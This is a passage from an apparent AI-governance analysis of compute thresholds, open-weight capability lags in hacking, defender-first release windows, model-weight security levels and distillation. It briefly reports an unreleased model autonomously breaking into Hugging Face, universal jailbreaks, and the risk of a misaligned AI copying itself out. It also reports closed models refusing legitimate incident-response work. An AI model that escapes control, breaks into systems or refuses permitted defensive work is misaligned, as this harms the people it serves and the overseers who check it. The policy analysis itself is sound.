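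David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25-operation threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and thereby help the richest laboratories. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's figures weaken that comparison, since some frontier models evidently used less than a tenth of that amount. His concern about smaller companies is harder to dismiss. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would spare many of them, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

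Rising spending causes the opposite problem by pushing more and more models over a fixed threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to either deal with many models or raise the threshold over time.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the regulator's aim. A regulator with a frontier target, who wants to watch the few largest models at any given time, can raise the threshold as training runs grow. One with a fixed-capability target has to keep lowering it, so a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

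International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters have a similar weakness. One proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that monitors could see every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. In the discussion that backslashN started, one commenter concluded that secret projects are probably easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Another thought the threshold might still hold for now. That commenter guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that this year's better methods would cut the requirement to about a third. Matching Fable 5 would then take about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold, and another improvement of the same size would bring the requirement well below it.

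Kaplan proposes testing finished models directly instead. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's proposal combines tests of what a model can do, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to developing its successors. It would also place independent assessors inside the laboratories. These tests would catch a dangerous model no matter how little computing went into it. They are slower and more expensive than counting operations, so a regulator might still use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test.

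### Gains made outside the model

Tests of a finished model can underestimate its eventual capabilities, because people can improve the model afterwards. Goemans and colleagues call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds.

- Inference gains come from spending more computing while the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text to work through the problems.
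- Systems gains come from better scaffolding. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of this kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
- Asset gains come from things that few people have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Research they cite found that specialised data can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computing.

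In the date formula, a gain like this reduces the starting cost. A gain equivalent to a k-fold increase in training compute brings the group's date forward by ln(k)/ln(g) years. If g is 6, tools equivalent to a 5-fold increase (an invented figure) would bring it forward by about 11 months. A 1,000-fold gain from special data would remove the entire 3.9-year wait in the earlier example, but only a group that already had such data could get it.

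A count of training operations leaves out gains from improving the system built around a model. These gains usually cost little compared with training, and once someone has worked out a good set-up, others can copy it freely. Developers look for such gains before release but can't try everything that outsiders will later think of. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system for misuse around Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

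Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. This fits the date formula well, since a tester can set the resources to the budget B of the most concerning group and repeat the test as tools improve. They also propose rules for the companies that provide models, the systems built on them and the cloud services that run them. Cloud rules could cover large inference gains, which take a lot of computing, but would do little about someone running a small model at home. Goemans and colleagues would keep rules for models, and they accept that the underlying model may remain the main limit on what a system can do. The training-cost estimates will stay a reasonable guide if it does, but will tend to give dates that are too late if it doesn't.

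## Using closed-model safeguards before open-weight models catch up

Most wrongdoers will never train a powerful model themselves. Until they can download one, they have to go through the company that built it, and the company can refuse.

A developer that controls access to its model can ban accounts or withdraw the model, and it can also check who its customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The developer can add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. It can also monitor an account over time to notice a series of requests that look harmless individually but add up to an attack.

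Closed-model safeguards make a measurable difference. In tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, the simple tricks that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The nonprofit SaferAI found a similar contrast, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks.

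Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prompts get around a model's safeguards on many topics, but xAI and Google can still fix these weaknesses.

### When the protection ends

A closed model's safeguards prevent misuse of a capability only while the users it refuses can't get that capability elsewhere. Once an open-weight model can do the same task, those users can switch to it, and the safeguards no longer prevent much misuse, even if they work as well as before. They still matter for tasks that the closed model can do and no open-weight model can.

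Open-weight parity also comes later for some people than for others. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but, as Commey points out, it recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model. Few criminals own that many, though they may be able to rent access from a company that hosts open-weight models. A careful host could monitor them much as the original developer would. The closed model's safeguards therefore keep some of their value after parity against people who can neither run the open-weight model themselves nor find a careless host.

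### Measuring the gap in hacking

Researchers estimate how long closed-model safeguards will stay useful by finding the closed model that a new open-weight model matches in capability and counting the months between their releases.

AISI did this for hacking in July 2026, using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a general technical background, and eight would normally need at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

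The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. A range called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it found in internal tests through most of 2025.

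The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ. The estimates also leave out everything else an attack needs, such as skilled people and a way into the target.

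AISI trusts its range results less than its narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. When a model gets stuck, it is unclear whether the model lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did little to optimize their performance. It warns that its results do not apply to other capabilities, so they cannot be used to estimate the lag in biology.

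The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its general ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months.

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about that one success than about the average, so measuring the lag by averages can make defenders feel safer than they are.

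### Why the figures differ

Other estimates range from two to seven months. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate hacking index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, finds a lag of about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates the lag for individual models on another general index.

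| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Overall trend | 4.4 months |
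| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics test and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks from known flaws, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. When both models are close to full marks, a test can't show how far apart they are. For a similar reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing models from different periods on a single set of tests.

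Public tests can also overstate a model's ability if its training data included the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private.

The measured lag also depends on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka's second figure is higher only because it counts back from a later date, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, although a laboratory may have had an equally good model in private for months. That private period can help defence only if the laboratory shares the model with defenders.

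Someone planning around hacking should therefore use the lags measured on hacking tests and prepare for the short end of the range, about four months. A general index is a poor substitute because it can give a longer lag than the hacking tests, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2, or a shorter one, as Epoch AI's did.

### Whom a head start helps

Even an accurate estimate of the lag does not identify who benefits from it, because withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute. Commey notes that if a foreign intelligence agency already has a substitute, keeping a new model closed does not reduce the agency's capabilities and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Restriction can still be worthwhile then, but only if it prevents enough misuse by other people to outweigh the loss to defenders.

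A developer can try to get the benefits of both restriction and release by giving a model to selected defenders first and to everyone later. Commey calls this a defender-first window. A defender gets an exclusive head start only if it puts protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

Suppose that defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ a year, and the window lasts τ years. The chance density for finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

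P = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders beat the adversaries if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In the earlier example, slow defenders took two years on average (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries three months (λ = 4), so a one-year window gives P = 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or 0.11. With fast defenders, who take about five months (μ = 2.5), and slower adversaries, who take just over a year (λ = 0.95), P = 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)), or 0.70. Other windows give these results:

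| Length of window | Slow defenders, fast adversaries | Fast defenders, slower adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2% | 9% |
| 5 months | 9% | 55% |
| 1 year | 11% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 11% | 72% |

Extending the window beyond a year achieves almost nothing, even for the fast defenders. Doubling the slow defenders' speed would raise their one-year figure from 11% to 20%. When defenders are slow, a developer would do better to help them install repairs than to argue for a longer delay.

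Commey chose these rates to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. It would be a mistake to derive them from AISI's figures instead, such as by converting a six-month lag into a rate of 2 a year. The lag is the time between the release dates of two models, whereas λ describes when a particular group can use a substitute. A gang without the chips or skills to run an open-weight model may take longer than the lag, and a state that steals a closed model may take much less time. The formula also covers only one representative defender and ignores faulty repairs and the chance that a selected defender leaks the model.

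Commey also compares the defender-first window with three other policies: keeping the model closed permanently, publishing it with safeguards and publishing it with few safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions Commey allowed. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model closed was best in 32% of cases. It did best when misuse by casual wrongdoers was severe, which makes sense because they have the fewest substitutes for the model.

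### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the clearest real example of a defender-first window. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates its start to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model and withheld it from commercial release.

The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which shows that the search worked but not how much safer anyone became. Someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and users have to install it. In July, the American government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check AI-assisted findings and pass them to the operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that its announcement gave no figures for how quickly flaws were being repaired or how much harm the repairs had prevented. Without such figures,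 it is hard to tell whether the defenders' head start was useful.

The window narrowed in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. During the two-week delay before publishing the weights, Z.ai ran a small defender-first window for selected security partners, according to Axios. Even with the fast defenders and slower adversaries in the table, a two-week window gives only a 9% chance of success. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them.

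By then, the defenders in Glasswing had had nearly five months, and GLM-5.3 may still not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for any openly available model.

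### October 2026 and the argument over an open Mythos

The rush of disclosures in October included a flaw called PHP2Shell and flaws in the programming platform GitLab, and people began to talk about "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that cyberattack response specialists were under strain. Lambert took this strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now fixing software.

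A few weeks earlier, Lambert had responded to warnings that seemed exaggerated by arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Anthropic had written that if such capabilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more reasonable in predicting "chaos" as attackers discovered unknown flaws in almost all software.

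After the October disclosures, Lambert conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word and that the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. But Lambert still saw a large difference between technology companies working harder and public infrastructure breaking down, and the disruption so far had mostly affected companies that run large digital products.

The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weaker evidence for Lambert's view than they first appear. Defenders had already spent months searching for flaws by then, whereas attackers with Mythos Preview in April could have found them first. GLM-5.3 also seems to be worse than Mythos at building attacks, so an open release of Mythos might have done more harm.

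The October disclosures do not prove the warnings right either. A disclosure means that somebody, often a defender, has found a flaw and made it known. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had already reported a spike in disclosures in early July, before the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was publicly available, so the model cannot explain the whole increase. It would be more informative to know how many of the flaws that attackers used after August had already been found by Glasswing's defenders in the spring, and whether the victims had installed the patches.

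A developer with a new and more dangerous model cannot wait for that evidence. It cannot undo a mistaken decision to publish the weights, but it can still release the model after withholding it for a few months. This favours withholding when the developer is unsure, provided that defenders use the time and the delay does not harm them too much.

### The cost to defenders

Sometimes the delay seriously harms defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own unreleased models, which had been undergoing hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

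Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, it first tried leading closed models, but they refused. The evidence contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards apparently could not distinguish a victim examining an attack from an attacker preparing one. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the sensitive evidence away from other companies.

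Some people see this as a strong argument for open-weight models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster than their targets. He says a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do.

The incident shows that safeguards can block urgent defensive work, but not how often they do. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and nobody ran a controlled comparison of how much GLM-5.2 helped. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on closed models and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work that the closed models reject.

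Commey suggests another option, an emergency mode for incident responders whom the developer has already identified. The developer would authorise each case separately, keep the work in an isolated environment and review the records afterwards. The mode would have to be ready before an attack, since an organisation under attack has little time to prove who it is. Either arrangement would let defenders do this kind of work without giving attackers the same access.

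Neither would help defenders who were never given early access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this objection to the restrictions on Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools. The objection has some merit, although Z.ai had a product to promote. Small groups of volunteers maintain much widely used software, and early access for large companies does not protect programs those companies never examine. A model's developer can reduce this problem without publishing the weights by admitting more defenders to its early-access programme, though each addition increases the risk of a leak.

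### Safeguards that come with open weights

If safeguards kept working after a model's weights were published, developers would not have to choose between restricting the model and releasing it. At present, refusal training is almost the only safeguard that stays with published weights, and users can often remove it.

Refusal training may fail to block the help most useful to attackers, even before anyone tampers with the model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building attacks with no stated malicious purpose. Z.ai would have struggled to block those tasks without also blocking security researchers, who build attacks to prove that a flaw is real.

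In Commey's model, built-in safeguards are worth including if the casual misuse they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause for legitimate users. Separate classifiers, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, can help a company that wants to run an open-weight model responsibly, but an attacker can leave them out.

A developer can get more lasting protection by testing what its model could do in the worst case before publishing it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test from August 2025. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which had not reached OpenAI's "high" risk level in either field. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, and OpenAI decided to publish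 gpt-oss.

This approach protects people only if the developer keeps a model closed when it fails the test. Developers also cannot anticipate every later improvement in the tools around a model, so they should leave a margin below the capability level they consider dangerous.

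## Securing model weights before they are stolen or copied

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights gets the model without the safeguards around it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights. Fable 5 has more classifiers, which is why Anthropic released it generally and limited Mythos 5 to invited users, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

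Theft is the clearest example of an expiry event, because one successful copy permanently ends that model's protection. The developer may never find out. Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

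Apparently, no theft of a leading closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because states' operations rarely come to light. However, RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

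*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. There is no report that anyone copied the model's weights.

### The five security levels

RAND's report introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which company policies and later proposals refer to. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker a system should be able to keep out.

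| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers with no particular target | Standard commercial security products, access controls and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Good industry practice throughout the company, weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
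| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, extremely reliable suppliers, and eight independent layers |

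The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that meets the full SL5 list therefore has less assurance of getting the intended protection than one that meets the SL2 list.

Model weights are large files, so hardware that limits how fast data can leave storage can slow theft. Under a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte would take more than 11 days, during which the developer might notice. At a tenth of that speed, it would take nearly four months. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits incredibly useful, but others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

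### How long the highest levels take

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that some of the necessary measures might take years. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next. But a developer that has to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest work for the higher levels when it starts on the lower ones.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later wrote that the United States was still years from being able to protect its AI systems from hostile states. He proposed a two-to-three-year government-led programme and expected full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars.

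The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The first version covers only measures with long lead times, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Security features in AI chips, for instance, take years to develop, so a developer that approaches the manufacturer too late can't influence the design.

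The task force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, after a longer period of preparation. Nevo argues that preparation does not in itself slow AI progress. Activation would be much more disruptive, because only approved code could run near the weights and large amounts of data could move between sites only on encrypted physical media. That might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A developer can therefore prepare before it knows whether it will need SL5, and postpone the most disruptive part.

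The same preparations would help against a misaligned AI system that tried to copy itself elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against this to overlap substantially with those against states.

### What developers have committed to

Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's latest model at the time did not need them, but that it expected future models might. Anthropic was sensible to begin the work before it was sure of the need.

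That same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, so the two standards are not equivalent despite their similar names.

Anthropic also used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic will at least maintain its ASL-3 protections and fund ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly SL4 security for models that could replace scarce experts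 in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, but Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation alone.

Anthropic began two of the research projects in April 2026. The public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details about current protections, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but it makes the company's progress harder for outsiders to judge.

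OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, and also during development for models that reach "Critical". The earlier deadline is better suited to preventing theft, because a thief can take a model before its release. But Nevo found no commitment to concrete security measures in the framework. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly concluded that the framework's principles were too general to work out a security level from.

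In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Google DeepMind's policy, as Nevo described it in 2025, called for only SL2 even for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 would not reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee.

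Outsiders cannot compare these commitments with the companies' actual security levels, which are not public, as Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force pointed out in a talk titled *Security*. However, according to the commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, the company's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

Nevo doubts that market incentives will close such gaps. A company whose weights are stolen suffers only part of the resulting harm, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic's argument for dropping its unilateral commitments is an example of this concern about competitors.

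### When to start

A developer should start securing a model no later than this date:

latest start = date the model becomes worth stealing − lead time

A model can be worth stealing long before its release, or even if it is never released. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and tests many exploratory models it does not intend to release, including one called Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The calculation should therefore use the date when training might first produce the dangerous capability, rather than the launch date.

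Suppose that the defences take two years to build and that the developer expects a dangerous model in 12 to 30 months. If the model arrives in 30 months, the developer can wait up to six months before starting. If it arrives in 12 months, the developer needed to start a year ago, so it is already too late to be ready for every case in that range.

The next table shows why it should still start now. Its figures assume that every arrival date between 12 and 30 months is equally likely, that the defences work perfectly once finished, and that theft has a hazard rate of 0.3 a year until then.

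| Work starts | Defences ready | Chance of being ready before the model | Average time unprotected | Chance of theft before the defences are ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | Month 12 | 100% | None | 0% |
| Today | Month 24 | 33% | 4 months | 9% |
| In 3 months | Month 27 | 17% | 6 months | 14% |
| In 6 months | Month 30 | 0% | 9 months | 19% |
| In 12 months | Month 36 | 0% | 15 months | 31% |

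In an example with an invented, constant theft rate, waiting six months to secure a model's weights roughly doubles the chance that they are stolen. The size of the increase depends on the rate, but at any constant rate a longer delay makes theft more likely because the weights are unprotected for longer.

If the developer had already finished the long preparation and needed only six months for activation, it could wait until month 6 and still be ready for the earliest arrival. It can also postpone the model, as OpenAI did with its training run. If a model is found to be dangerous only after training, Nevo suggests using small prototype facilities as emergency secure sites. Meanwhile, the developer can let fewer people have access and keep fewer copies, which is much faster than building a new data centre.

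### Knowledge that leaves with people

A rival can learn how to train a similar model even if a developer's weights are perfectly secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the methods and know-how that substantially improve AI systems. A developer can keep its weights in a few secure places, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can reveal one in a brief conversation or take it to a new job, and publishing it in a paper makes it available to everyone.

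Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for insights, matching RAND's five classes of attacker. The main method is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the knowledge their work requires. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare, and all make it harder for researchers to learn from each other.

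A leaked insight usually does less immediate damage than stolen weights because the recipient still has to train a model, although the insight makes that training cheaper. If the cost of a capability is already falling 6-fold a year, a method that cuts the remaining cost to a third lets the recipient afford the capability about seven months sooner (ln(3)/ln(6) years). The recipient can also use the method in later models, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

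### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

Distillation also gets around weight security, since it needs only a model's outputs. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that this had gone on since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but call it the core of these companies' development strategy.

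Anthropic had already made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*.

Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, before the agencies' advisory. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

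The advisory does not settle this disagreement because it describes how much data the companies extracted, not how much their models improved as a result. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of them. This may be a mistake in the list, and it does not disprove the broader accusation.

GLM-5.3's hacking abilities came close to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public, so a developer can apparently nearly match a leading model's abilities without distilling that model. Z.ai may still have benefited from weaker or later American models, and the agencies allege that it distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude.

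The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information with each other and subtly alter the responses they give to suspected distillers. Altered responses could harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects. Defences against distillation need to be ready when a model becomes available to users, while defences against theft need to be ready earlier. Keeping a model private prevents large-scale distillation but does not prevent theft or the other substitute routes in Commey's model.

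### What is left after a theft

After a theft, better security can still protect the developer's next model. The thief needs computing power to run the stolen one, but this may not be much of an obstacle. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, $1,000 would pay for about 150 million words. A criminal gang seeking advice may need far fewer. A state that wants thousands of copies doing research would need many chips, so limits on its chip supply would still hinder it.

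Developers might one day make stolen weights harder to use by building models that run only on particular hardware. Barnett and colleagues give this technology their lowest grade for readiness.

The threat of sabotage may also discourage a state from making full use of a stolen model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can use this threat to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This could work even if nobody had noticed the theft, because a large AI project is hard to hide. The threat would hardly deter a small gang using a few rented machines. For such groups, Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on keeping dangerous capabilities out of their reach, which is no longer possible once a group has stolen the model.

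Discovering a theft quickly is also valuable, because the developer can at least tell defenders that their adaptation buffer has ended, so they can hurry to install the repairs they already have. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included decoy weight files that reveal an intruder who touches them. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, classes the unauthorised removal of a dangerous model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026).

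## Setting chip export controls before stocks build up

Export controls limit how many chips a country can buy, which can hinder both a state that has stolen a model and one that wants to train its own. They reduce the flow of new chips but not the existing stock, because a government cannot recall chips already delivered abroad.

The value of an export control depends partly on how many chips buyers already have when it takes effect. Buyers who expect a control can order early, and those who find a gap in one have a reason to use it before the government closes it.

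### Buying ahead of the rules

The best-documented case of stockpiling involves high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and mounted beside an AI processor. Reuters' *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (August 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been buying more HBM since the start of the year because they expected American restrictions. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

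The United States announced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of this memory in total, 7 million of them in that month. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor needs about eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for roughly 875,000 processors, more than the 800,000 or so Ascend processors of all types that Huawei made in 2025.

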